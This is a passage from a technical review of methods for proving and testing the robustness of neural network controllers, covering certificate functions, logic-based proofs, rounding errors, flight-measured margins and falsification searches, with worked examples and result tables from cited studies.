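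The controller has only 16 activation functions, so the matrix in its inequality has 21 rows: four for the states of the plant and controller, one for the uncertainty and one for each activation function. A network as large as those in ACAS Xu would need more than 300 rows, and training may have to solve the inequality again after every update. The method assumes a linear plant, although it can include nonlinear parts if a quadratic constraint describes them. Each such constraint widens the class of systems the proof must cover, which usually lowers the margin it can certify.

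### Keep-Close

Many developers will already have a trained network that they do not want to change. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) analyses such a network by comparing its loop with a reference loop that uses a trusted linear controller. Both loops start in the same state, and the proof gives a number γ that limits how far their outputs can separate, rather than a gain or phase margin. The energy of the difference (the square root of its squared size summed over time) is less than γ times the combined energy of the reference loop's input and state.

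The two commands differ for two reasons. First, the network responds to the real plant's state, which is not quite the reference state, and the network's slope at a point between the two states determines how much that gap changes its command. Second, even in the same state, the network's command would differ from the linear controller's because training is imperfect. The method approximates this training error with a linear formula and puts a quadratic constraint on the remainder. Separate constraints cover unmodelled dynamics, nonlinearities and time delays in the plant. A matrix inequality like the one above then gives γ.

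The simpler of the two examples is a robot arm with one joint, controlled by a network with 13 hidden units. The uncertainty is the difference between the joint angle and its sine, which enters through gravity. The computed γ is 0.04009, or about 4%. The slopes that Zenati and Aouf list for the network are inconsistent with this result. Near the rest position, the network's torque would push the arm away at 11.21 per radian, while gravity pulls it back at only 10 per radian. That loop is unstable, so either the listed slopes contain an error or the bound does not apply to the network they describe.

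The larger example is a capsule landing on Mars under a controller with three layers of 40 units. Aerodynamic drag is the main nonlinearity, and winds reach up to 20 metres per second. The bounds are 9.9%, 19.9% and 15.8% for the three position coordinates and between 1.2% and 2.4% for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings, the capsule started more than 8 kilometres away in one horizontal direction and about 4 kilometres away in the other, and the final errors were at most 170 and 460 metres.

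Zenati and Aouf draw their bound on the error's energy as a band around the reference path that the real path never leaves. An energy bound does not justify such a band, because a large but very short error contains little energy. They also prove a theorem about the largest error at any moment, but they do not report that value in their examples. Even a valid band would not establish a safe landing unless every path inside it were safe, and one of their plots shows a failed landing that stays within the predicted region.

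Neither example contains a time delay, so the method's treatment of delays remains theoretical. The analysis also assumes continuous time, so it leaves out the sampling and computation delays of a digital controller. It requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

### Margins measured in flight

NASA has measured the margins of a neural controller in flight, on a modified F-15. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the measurements. The aircraft was part of a NASA and Boeing programme that ran from 1999 to 2009, according to *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022). Flights of the programme's second neural system began in 2006 and continued into 2008.

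A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and a neural network adjusted its pitch command. The network was a weighted sum of seven signals, much simpler than a deep network. Its weights changed in flight whenever the aircraft failed to follow the desired response. When the weights are fixed, the network is linear, so classical margins apply to it.

To imitate damage, engineers multiplied the response of the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, to the angle of the airflow. A multiplier of 1 was normal, and more negative values made the aircraft less stable. The pilot then moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequencies. Engineers measured how the aircraft responded to its tail surfaces and combined this with a mathematical model of the controller to obtain the loop response. As a check, they used the same data to predict the closed-loop response, and the prediction closely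 matched a direct measurement.

In the table below, the gain margin is how much gain the loop could lose and still remain stable. Each delay margin is calculated from the phase margin and the frequency at which Bosworth measured it.

| Canard multiplier | Without adaptation: gain, phase, delay | With adaptation: gain, phase, delay |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB, 47.3°, 0.24 s | 6.3 dB, 47.1°, 0.21 s |
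| −1.00 | 3.1 dB, 41.3°, 0.24 s | 6.5 dB, 47.3°, 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB, 27.6°, 0.21 s | 4.6 dB, 41.3°, 0.22 s |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB, 17.4°, 0.15 s | 5.0 dB, 46.3°, 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB, 12.4°, 0.12 s | Not flown |

At a multiplier of −1.50, the loop could lose 44% of its gain before going unstable with adaptation, compared with 18% without it. Only the adaptive system reached both a 6 dB gain margin and a 45-degree phase margin, which it did in the two milder cases. In those cases, however, the aircraft tolerated slightly less delay with the network than without it, because adaptation made the loop respond faster and a given delay adds more phase lag in a faster loop.

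These margins apply to a network whose weights are frozen at their average over the manoeuvre, but the real weights kept changing. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.50 without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit and the loop's gain rose further. This reduced the margin against a gain increase at high frequencies, where the airframe can start to vibrate. The network adapted only to errors in following the desired response and had no measurement of its margins, so it would not have reacted until oscillations began. Bosworth recommended making the measured margin an input to the adaptation.

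## How can safety be proved for all time, and can training enlarge the margin?

The disk-margin proof for neural controllers uses a certificate function, a function V of the state that can never rise above its starting value. Checking how V changes over a single step, from every state in a region, is enough to prove this bound for a run of any length. The approach also works with a non-quadratic V and a nonlinear plant. In much recent work, V is a neural network trained together with the controller.

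### From one step to every step

A Lyapunov function measures how far the state is from its target and falls at every step until the state reaches it. In the earlier example, the next x is 1.2x + u and the network commands u = −0.7x. Each step halves x, so V = |x| is a Lyapunov function. A barrier function proves that the state stays out of an unsafe set. It is low wherever the loop may start and high in every unsafe state, and no step may lead from low values to high ones. The idea is about two decades old. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) cites a 2004 paper by Prajna and Jadbabaie on verifying safety this way.

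Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, combine the two in one function. The task is to reach a goal set while avoiding an unsafe set. For two levels β < α and a positive number ε, the function must satisfy:

V(x) ≤ β for every starting state

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state

V(x) − V(next x) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β

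V must also never go below some number c. At the start V is at most β, so the last condition applies and the next state has a lower V. That value is also below β, so the condition applies again, and so on. V therefore never reaches α, and the state never becomes unsafe. Since V cannot fall below c, the state enters the goal within (β − c)/ε steps.

Suppose x starts within 0.4 of zero, anything beyond 0.5 is unsafe, and the goal is to get within 0.2. With V = |x|, β is 0.4, α is 0.5 and c is 0. Outside the goal, each step lowers V by at least 0.1, so the bound is four steps, though the state actually reaches the goal in one.

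These conditions do not constrain the loop after it reaches the goal, so a certificate for "swing the pendulum upright without hitting the stops" does not prove that the pendulum stays upright. For a task that never ends, such as keeping to a lane, the engineer must also prove that no step leads out of the permitted region.

### Adding the deviation

The robust version changes only the last condition. V must fall by ε at every state y that the deviation could produce, instead of only at the next state the model predicts:

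V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε for every y within δ of the predicted next state

The same argument then holds even if the deviation changes at every step, because the condition allows for the worst one each time. In the example, if gusts push x by up to w, a state within 0.5 of zero moves to at most 0.25 + w from zero. It therefore stays within 0.5 forever if w is at most 0.25, the same margin that algebra gave earlier. To guarantee that |x| keeps falling until it is within 0.2, w must be below 0.1.

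The first of two ways to check the robust condition uses slack in the ordinary condition. If V has Lipschitz constant L, moving the next state by δ changes V by at most Lδ. So if V falls by at least ε at the predicted state, it falls by at least ε − Lδ at the displaced one. For example, if V falls by at least 0.1 per step and L is 2, V still falls when the next state is displaced by less than 0.05. This method needs only a proof for the undisturbed loop and an upper bound on L, which an engineer can get by multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices. The result is conservative because it assumes that every displacement points in the direction in which V rises fastest.

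The other way is to make the deviation an input to the verifier, which searches over states and deviations together. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak do this with alpha-beta-CROWN. Their actuator error is at most a fraction α of the command u, so they write it as α·s·u and give the verifier s as an extra input between −1 and 1. They turn the whole condition, including its "if" and "and" parts, into a single function that the verifier must prove positive. That function is zero at the rest point, so they exclude a small ball around that point from the check, and the proof does not cover it.

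Checking the robust condition directly can prove a much larger displacement than the slack calculation does. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the slack calculation guarantees a displacement of about 0.0012 for one pendulum certificate and 0.005 for one spacecraft certificate. A verifier that checked the robust condition directly proved 0.0084 and 0.0172 for the same certificates. The slack argument also fails at the edges of the goal and unsafe sets in these examples, because the researchers overwrite V with fixed values inside those sets, which makes it jump at their borders.

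### The training loop

Checking a certificate is easier than finding one. Wang and colleagues first train a controller by reinforcement learning and fit an initial V to it. They then train both networks on sampled states, using a loss that adds up how far V exceeds β at starting states and how far its decrease falls short of ε elsewhere. When the loss is zero, the conditions hold at every sample, but they may still fail between samples.

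A verifier therefore searches the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, the program samples new states around it, gives them at least 100 times the weight of ordinary samples, and trains both networks again. This loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, or after 12 hours. In one set of spacecraft experiments, successful runs took three to nine rounds.

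Wang and colleagues tried three changes to the loss to obtain a larger margin. The first, adversarial training, uses an optimiser to search for the displaced next state with the highest V, and requires V to fall there too. The second adds Lδ to the required fall. The third keeps the required fall unchanged but penalises a large Lipschitz constant, so that V changes more gently from state to state.

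Other researchers bring the proof into training. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues split the region into boxes during training and keep those boxes for the final check. On a simplified quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, they certified a region 164 times larger than a counterexample-guided method did, and verification was more than 11 times faster. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) compute the loss over whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of zero is already a proof. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate and a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks it.

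### Larger regions for a pendulum

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak tested their method on a simulated 0.15 kg pendulum that a motor must balance upright. The motor is barely strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller is a recurrent network with eight ReLUs and two memory variables. In one experiment, an unknown torque of up to 10% of the motor's limit disturbs the pendulum, and the proof must also bound how strongly the loop amplifies this torque. In the other, the motor delivers between 75% and 125% of the commanded torque. The table gives the area of certified starting states, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time.

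| Method | Disturbing torque | Uncertain motor |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 (2 seconds) | 0.80 (2 seconds) |
| Verifier, before training | 8.2 (9 minutes) | 6.0 (21 minutes) |
| Verifier, after training V only | 10.8 (36 minutes) | 7.1 (106 minutes) |
| Verifier, after training V and controller | 12.5 (32 minutes) | 8.1 (115 minutes) |

In the first experiment, the final region is 78 times larger than the one from the matrix inequality, mostly because of the verifier rather than training. With the same controller and the same V, the verifier alone certified a region 51 times larger. The matrix inequality replaces gravity's sine curve and the torque limit with loose quadratic constraints, while the verifier uses the functions themselves. Training then multiplied the area by 1.52. In the second experiment, the verifier contributed a factor of 7.6 and training a factor of 1.35.

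With the trained V, a better proof could enlarge the certified region only slightly. In the first experiment, a search found no violation up to an area of 13.1, which is 5% more than the certified 12.5. Certifying a larger region would require a different V or controller.

These experiments keep the size of the deviation fixed and enlarge the set of starting states, so strictly speaking they do not enlarge the margin over the deviation.

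### Larger deviations for a pendulum and a spacecraft

Wang and colleagues did enlarge the deviation that could be proved safe. They trained controllers for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and for a spacecraft approaching another, which has four (two positions and two velocities). At every step, a deviation can move each state variable by up to δ. The table shows the largest δ for which the verifier proved safety, first in the paper's main comparison and then as an average over five repetitions.

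| Training | Pendulum, main | Pendulum, average | Spacecraft, main | Spacecraft, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Penalty on the Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Lδ added to the required fall | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 4.6 times, calculated by dividing the increase from 0.0015 to 0.0084 by 0.0015. However, the ordinary controller in that comparison was unusually weak. Over five repetitions, the best method for each task raised the average certified bound by a factor of about 1.9, which is still useful and a more realistic estimate of what training can add.

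The spacecraft weighs 12 kg, its thrusters push with up to 1 newton, and a step lasts one second, so full thrust changes its speed by 0.083 metres per second in a step. A bound of 0.0172 metres per second therefore covers thrusters that deliver up to 20% more or less thrust than the controller commands, although nobody named thruster faults as a class of deviation.

For the pendulum, a single bound, δ = 0.0084, applies to both angle and angular speed, which hides how small it is for angular speed. In angle, the controller can withstand a displacement of 0.0084 radians, about half a degree, every twentieth of a second. But by the paper's equations, full torque changes the angular speed by 8 radians per second in a single step, so an error of about a thousandth of full torque would reach the bound.

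### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

An engineer can also prove safety for all time without a numerical V, by writing the control loop as a program and reasoning about it in logic. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that mix computation with continuous motion. Its central formula means that a property holds after every run of a program, however many times the program repeats a loop. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after each pass through the loop.

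In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) explain how to prove safety for all time using a car whose position p must stay above zero. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds, and a rule called a control envelope allows any v for which p + Tv is above zero. Any allowed velocity keeps p above zero up to and including the next choice, so the invariant holds forever. The proof covers every controller that obeys the control envelope.

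The next step is to check whether the network obeys the envelope for every p above zero. This check involves only the network's inputs and outputs, so an open-loop verifier can do it. Open-loop proofs were too weak earlier because nobody had shown which commands were safe, but here the logical proof has already done so.

Prebet and colleagues proved such an envelope for a car following another on a highway. The proof allows the following car's reaction time to be anything up to T and its braking strength to be anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, and both can vary during the drive. These limits are symbols rather than numbers, so a single proof covers all their values. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is up to one second, and the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the following car's minimum braking strength is 5 metres per second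 squared, the envelope lets it coast only when the gap exceeds about 64 metres. Lowering that minimum to 4 raises the required gap to about 86 metres.

### Rounding as a named deviation

Murray's false certificates arose because the computer running the network rounds numbers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, treat rounding, along with errors in sensing and actuation, as a deviation with a size.

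Teuber and colleagues first find that a safe envelope can have a margin of zero. Consider a robot that can only move towards a wall. The envelope lets it choose any speed that does not take it into the wall before the next decision, which is safe with exact numbers. But once the robot touches the wall, it must command exactly zero, and the slightest error pushes it in. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can still carry the robot forward step by step and it cannot undo them. If the robot can reverse, it can keep a reserve of distance from the wall. They check whether an envelope is robust with a game in which one player chooses a permitted command and an opponent chooses the error. The envelope is robust if the first player always has a safe choice.

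In their example, a simple formula stands in for the network. At the wall it commands −0.5, which makes the robot back away. If the sensor reads the distance 0.25 too long, the command is −0.256. If the actuator then adds 0.25, the robot still backs away, at 0.006. They proved that errors within these bounds are safe at every distance up to 100. The designer can also use the bounds to decide how much rounding to allow in the hardware. A program that selects number formats cut the calculation from 32 bits to at most 17 and from 68 processor cycles to 30.

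The same analysis exposed a fault in an existing proof for adaptive cruise control. The old envelope relied on the car braking at exactly full force, so even a tiny error made it unsafe. After revising it, the researchers proved a network with 256 ReLUs safe for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. Verification took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when assuming no error. They also obtained proofs for two collision-avoidance networks that choose between fixed advisories. Any rounding error can change the advice near the boundary between two advisories, so the proof has to show that both are safe there.

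### The network's imitation error as a named deviation

A network that imitates a trusted controller never copies it perfectly, and the error can be treated as another named deviation. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first command, then plans again from the new state. Robust MPC keeps the plan far enough inside the limits that disturbances up to a chosen size cannot push the system past them. It is reliable but slow, which makes a fast imitation attractive.

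Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, design the MPC to tolerate any command error up to ε, then train a network whose error should stay below ε. Their bound is

error ≤ largest error at a training sample + (L₁ + L₂) × distance to the nearest sample

where L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the MPC's command and the network's command change with the state. If the samples are close enough together, the two commands cannot drift far apart between them.

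The main example is a chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations. The MPC allows a command error of 0.05, a tenth of the command's range. With constants of 3.15 and 3.5 and an error of 0.01 at the samples, every state must lie within 0.006 of a sample. Meeting this requirement took 6.4 million samples. The trained network computed a command in 0.59 milliseconds on average, about 35 times faster than the MPC. Over 16,000 commands in simulation, its largest error was 0.0009, far below the limit.

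The weak point is L₁, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated from slopes at 10,000 states. The MPC's command may change faster somewhere between those states. If it changed three times as fast in one place, the bound there would rise to almost 0.09 and the guarantee would fail. The theorem also requires the nearest sample to lie in the same smooth piece of the MPC's control law, which even spacing does not ensure. The excellent simulation results suggest that neither problem occurs in practice for this reactor, but the guarantee remains unproven.

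### What limits these proofs

The number of state variables is the main obstacle. Under Alsmeier and colleagues' formula, adding a fifth concentration with the same range would multiply the 6.4 million samples by about 67. Reachability tools can handle more variables because they follow a narrow bundle of paths for a limited time, whereas a certificate must hold at every state in its region. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way*, Sicun Gao of the University of California at San Diego calls scalability "the key bottleneck". One remedy, described in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, is to divide a hard task into stages and give each its own certificate.

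Larger deviations also leave a smaller region to certify. When the example controller's command is limited to ±1 and there are no gusts, the state returns to zero from any start within 5 of it. With gusts of up to w, the largest region that the state can never leave reaches to 5(1 − w), which is 4.5 for gusts of 0.1 and 2.5 for gusts of 0.5. For gusts above 0.71, no such region exists. Allowing for deviations also shrinks the usable region in robust MPC. For a drone with a thrust range of 60 newtons, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed for a thrust error of 3 newtons. By the end of a 30-step plan, this allowance had reduced the usable range of altitudes by 31% and of velocities by 37%.

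Every proof here also needs a model of the plant. A modelling error is harmless if it never shifts the next state by more than δ, but someone has to show that it stays within that bound. Prebet and colleagues found a more basic mismatch. In the highway simulator's default configuration, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. If a car is travelling at 10 with a target of 20, and the network outputs "brake", the target drops to 15 and the car speeds up to reach it. The proof assumed that braking slows the car, so it did not apply to that configuration, and they had to train a new network.

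### Trained robustness without a certificate

Training against deviations often makes a controller more robust, but good results in simulation can hide serious weaknesses. Wang and colleagues attacked their spacecraft controllers by choosing, at every step, the displacement that raised V the most. The adversarially trained controllers were trained on displacements of up to 0.01 and always reached the goal at that size. They succeeded in 51% of runs at 0.03 and only 17% at 0.05, half the rate of ordinarily trained controllers. Controllers trained with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant succeeded in 83% of runs at 0.05. This is encouraging but not a guarantee, because 0.05 is far above their certified bound of 0.0172. Under random displacements of up to 0.05, every controller succeeded in every run, so random testing did not reveal these differences.

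The highway study shows that a network can pass many simulated tests and still fail verification. After their first network failed verification, Prebet and colleagues trained another with frequent emergency stops by the car in front. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with a braking car ahead, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of inputs in which it broke the envelope. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead and 4,852 in ordinary traffic. A few dozen of the crashes with a braking car ahead and 181 of those in ordinary traffic happened even when the controlled car braked as hard as it could, because the simulator's time steps were too coarse. Almost all the crashes that the network caused still happened when the researchers used finer steps.

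## How do testers find the smallest deviation that breaks a controller?

The highway controller had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs because random traffic rarely produced the situations in which it failed. Falsification searches for such situations by using an optimiser to choose each simulated run from the results of earlier ones, until the requirement fails. The tester needs neither the plant's equations nor the network's weights, so the method works on systems far too large for the proofs in the previous sections. Each failure also puts an upper bound on the margin.

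### Driving the robustness value below zero

The optimiser's score is the robustness value from signal temporal logic, which is negative when a run breaks the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. The optimiser chooses ten numbers, seven that describe how the throttle changes over the run and three that describe the brake. If the driver releases the throttle partway through, the car peaks at 119.6 and the value is about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and breaks the requirement, with a value of about −0.2.

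The robustness value shows that the 119.6 run came close to failing, so the optimiser tries similar inputs next. A plain pass or fail would give that run the same result as one in which the car never moved. The robustness value can't guide the search when many different inputs get the same score, as happens with some requirements on the same car's gear, which is a whole number.

The score can also have kinks and several low points, so most tools use search methods that don't use its slope. Zhang and colleagues mainly use CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them, and repeats.

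### Why small and breaking are conflicting goals

Almost any controller fails if the deviation is large enough, and the designer learns little from such a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest deviation that breaks the controller, reasoning that small deviations are more likely to occur. But shrinking the deviation usually raises the robustness value, which the search is also trying to lower.

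Minimising the sum of the robustness value and the size of the deviation does not reliably find the smallest deviation that breaks the controller. In the earlier example, a sensor that always reads e too low eventually pushes x to 1.4e, so over a long run the robustness value is 0.5 − 1.4e and the smallest breaking error is 0.357. No fixed weight on e makes the optimiser settle at that error. Adding e gives 0.5 − 0.4e, which is lowest at the largest error allowed, while adding 2e gives 0.5 + 0.6e, which is lowest at zero error.

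### The two-layer search on CarRun

Zhang and colleagues split the problem into an outer search over deviations and an inner search for the worst run under each one. Their main example is CarRun, a simulated four-wheeled car that must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. Its steering and speed multipliers set how strongly the car responds to its neural controller, so changing them simulates actuators that respond more or less strongly than the designers expected. The car stays between the boundaries at the nominal values but swerves across one at some others.

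The outer search picks a batch of multiplier pairs. For each pair, the program builds a car with those multipliers, and the inner search looks for the run with the lowest robustness value. The outer search then scores the pair on that value and on the pair's distance from nominal, records the smallest breaking deviation so far, and picks the next batch. The inner search ignores the size of the deviation, so low robustness and small deviation are no longer traded off within a single score.

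Sometimes the robustness values give the outer search little guidance. At the two CarRun deviations compared earlier, which are almost equally far from nominal, the worst values were 0.130 and 0.125. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a heuristic that compares the worst run under a deviation, T, with the worst run under nominal conditions, T₀. Each run is a long list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

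similarity = (T · T₀) / (‖T‖ ‖T₀‖)

The reasoning is that a learned controller tends to fit the plant it trained on, so a run that looks very different from the nominal one suggests that failure is near. The similarities for the two deviations were 0.900 and 0.995, so the search leans towards the deviation with 0.900, even though its robustness value is slightly higher. Cosine similarity does not reflect changes in scale. If every number in a run doubled, the similarity would still be 1, although a car that swings twice as far to the side may well cross a boundary.

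### Results on six systems

The experiment compared three methods on six simulated systems, with three runs per method and a budget of 10,000 simulations per run. The two-layer methods spent this budget on 100 deviations with 100 simulations each. The one-layer method used existing falsifiers with the distance added to the score. The table gives the smallest breaking deviation each method found, in normalised units that are not comparable between systems.

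| System | What deviates | One-layer | Two-layer | Two-layer with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Both masses, pole length, pushing force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | Wind, turbulence, gravity | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | Force, speed and steering multipliers | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | Speed and steering multipliers | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
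| Adaptive cruise control | Car's mass, lead car's acceleration limits | Not supported | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | Inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

In CarCircle, a car must follow a circle without crossing the walls on either side. The smallest breaking deviation found by a one-layer search was 0.143, and a better search found one of 0.068 for the same controller. A tester who had stopped after the one-layer search would have reported an upper bound more than twice as high as necessary.

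The heuristic did worse on two systems. On adaptive cruise control, the smallest breaking deviation found with the heuristic was a quarter larger than the smallest found without it, although the heuristic found 110 breaking deviations instead of 43. On the water tank, it did worse than even the one-layer search. Zhang and colleagues note that the heuristic encourages wider exploration, which also raised the average size of the breaking deviations on four of the six systems. They ran each method three times and give no figures for the spread, so a difference as small as the one on CarRun may be chance. An engineer can run all three methods and keep the smallest result, since a breaking deviation is equally valid whichever method finds it.

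An exhaustive search soon requires too many simulations. Zhang and colleagues mapped the safe and unsafe regions by running a falsifier in every cell of a 20 by 20 grid. At 100 simulations per cell, such a grid needs 40,000 simulations for two parameters and 16 million for the four parameters of the cart and pole.

### Faster falsifiers

Most work since then has tried to find any violation with fewer simulations, which is the task of the inner search. ARCH-COMP has a separate category for this, in which each tool gets ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Eight tools took part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) names no winner because each tool did well on different problems. One newcomer, CRLFal, trains a network to choose the inputs and rewards it during the run for behaviour that contributes to a violation.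 On a requirement about the gap between two cars in a line of five, CRLFal found a violation in eight of ten attempts, after 44 simulations on average, while random sampling found none.

Another approach is to learn a simpler model of the system and search the model instead. FReaK fits a linear model to simulated runs, computes the model's reachable sets and solves for the input with the lowest robustness value. Among the 2025 competition tools, it performed best on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues examined. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) applies optimal control to a learned model. The learned model may be wrong, so a violation found in it counts only if it also occurs in the original system.

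Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model as the optimiser. It receives the requirement, the signal names and the results of earlier runs, and proposes the next input. It ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, and on six of them it found a violation with its first simulation in every attempt. The names made a large difference on the speed requirement, where a smaller model needed 25 simulations on average when the prompt only numbered the inputs, and 1.4 when the prompt named the throttle, brake and speed and stated the requirement. The method was much weaker on a neural controller that positions a levitating magnet, where the names give little hint of what will fail. With a limit of 100 simulations, it found a violation of the main requirement in one of ten attempts. Random sampling found one in all ten, and although it was allowed more simulations, it needed only 39 on average.

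FalsifyAI, a method designed for neural controllers, also uses coverage, a measure of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), it keeps inputs that increase coverage and searches near them for lower robustness values. *Dynasto* (2026) splits the search for driving failures into two parts, much as Zhang and colleagues do. Reinforcement learning controls the behaviour of other traffic, and an evolutionary search chooses the initial conditions.

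The competition's scores count simulations until the first violation within fixed input ranges, so they don't measure how small a breaking deviation a tool can find. The two-layer program can use different falsifiers for its inner search, so a faster one should still help by leaving more of the simulation budget for trying other deviations.

### The most likely failure

Zhang and colleagues use distance from nominal as a rough guide to likelihood, whereas adaptive stress testing uses likelihood directly and searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lee and colleagues used it to find likely mid-air collisions with a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. A learning agent chooses the disturbance at each step, and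 its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, the agent receives a penalty based on how far the run was from one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure earns the highest total reward if the penalty is large enough.

If the disturbances are independent gusts from a normal distribution, the most likely failure is the one with the smallest sum of squared gusts, which is the energy measure of size from earlier. In the example where gusts push x towards a limit of 0.5, the most likely failure is a series of gusts in one direction, each twice as strong as the one before, ending at 0.375. If the standard deviation is 0.1, this series is about 23 times as likely as a single gust of 0.5.

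Sitorus and colleagues apply the method to a ship with a collision avoidance system. The agent steers several other ships towards it. To prevent implausible zigzags, the agent can choose a new waypoint for a ship only once that ship has reached its previous one, and each waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination. An earlier version with a single hostile ship produced only near misses. The new agent also has a memory, because the simulator combines sealed models from different suppliers and exposes only part of their state. Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained agent works in different encounters and can also test another version of the avoidance system, so it is useful for comparing the two.

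### How far simulator error can move the result

A search for the smallest breaking deviation tends to end at cases where the requirement only just fails, which is where simulator error matters most. The car at full throttle exceeded its limit of 120 by 0.2, so a simulator that overstates speed by 0.2% could have produced that failure by itself.

If a requirement compares signals with fixed thresholds and every simulated signal stays within ε of the real one, the simulated robustness value is wrong by at most ε. A value below −ε therefore means that the real system also violates the requirement. However, ε is hard to establish because small modelling errors can build up as the loop runs.

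Simulator error can also change the size of the smallest breaking deviation, and the change is much larger in a loop that is already close to instability. In the sensor example, suppose the simulator uses a growth factor of 1.2 but the real plant has 1.25, an error of about 4%. For the network that commands −0.7 times its measurement, the smallest breaking sensor error is 0.357 in the simulator but 0.321 on the real plant, a drop of 10%. For the network that commands −0.25 times its measurement, it drops from 0.1 to zero, because x no longer shrinks between steps and any constant sensor error eventually pushes it past the limit.

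Two simulations of the same model can give different results. Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some violations that the tool FalCAuN reported, partly because the simulation settings differed and partly because the tool ignores some behaviour between sampling points. In another case, a results file contained a throttle angle of 61.2 degrees, a value the rules did not allow, because an angle just below 61.2 had been rounded up.

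The difference between a simulator and real hardware may well be larger. Zhang and colleagues list friction, mass, contact between surfaces and actuator errors as likely causes, but they ran their experiments entirely in simulation and did not measure this difference. As a partial remedy, an engineer who doubts the simulator's value for friction can add friction to their search as another deviation.

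### What engineers do with a breaking deviation

Before changing anything, an engineer should replay the failure with a finer time step or a more detailed simulator, and check that the real plant could produce it. If both checks confirm the failure, Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining the controller or building a monitor that detects when the system is drifting into an unsafe region.

Retraining the controller with the deviation that broke it changes the weights, so earlier tests and proofs no longer apply and the search has to start again. Retraining can also fail, as it did for the highway network.

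The engineer can also narrow the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For CarRun, the new limit would have to be well below 0.156, because the search may have missed a smaller breaking deviation. Only a proof can show how far below is enough. Narrowing the domain works better for conditions that operators can check in advance, such as tyre wear or forecast wind, than for sudden gusts.

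A monitor measures the deviation during operation and hands control to a backup controller when the deviation grows too large. It has to do this while recovery is still possible. In the earlier example with a limited command, the point of no return fell to x = 2 when the growth factor rose to 1.5, so no backup controller can recover if the monitor reacts at x = 2.1.

### When the search finds nothing

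In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a recurrent neural network controls a steam condenser. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run, while the input varies by only 0.25% around its normal value. In 2026, every tool with a reported result failed to break this requirement, some after ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. These results did not mean the controller was safe, because FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had broken the same requirement in all ten of its attempts in 2025, after 45 simulations on average.

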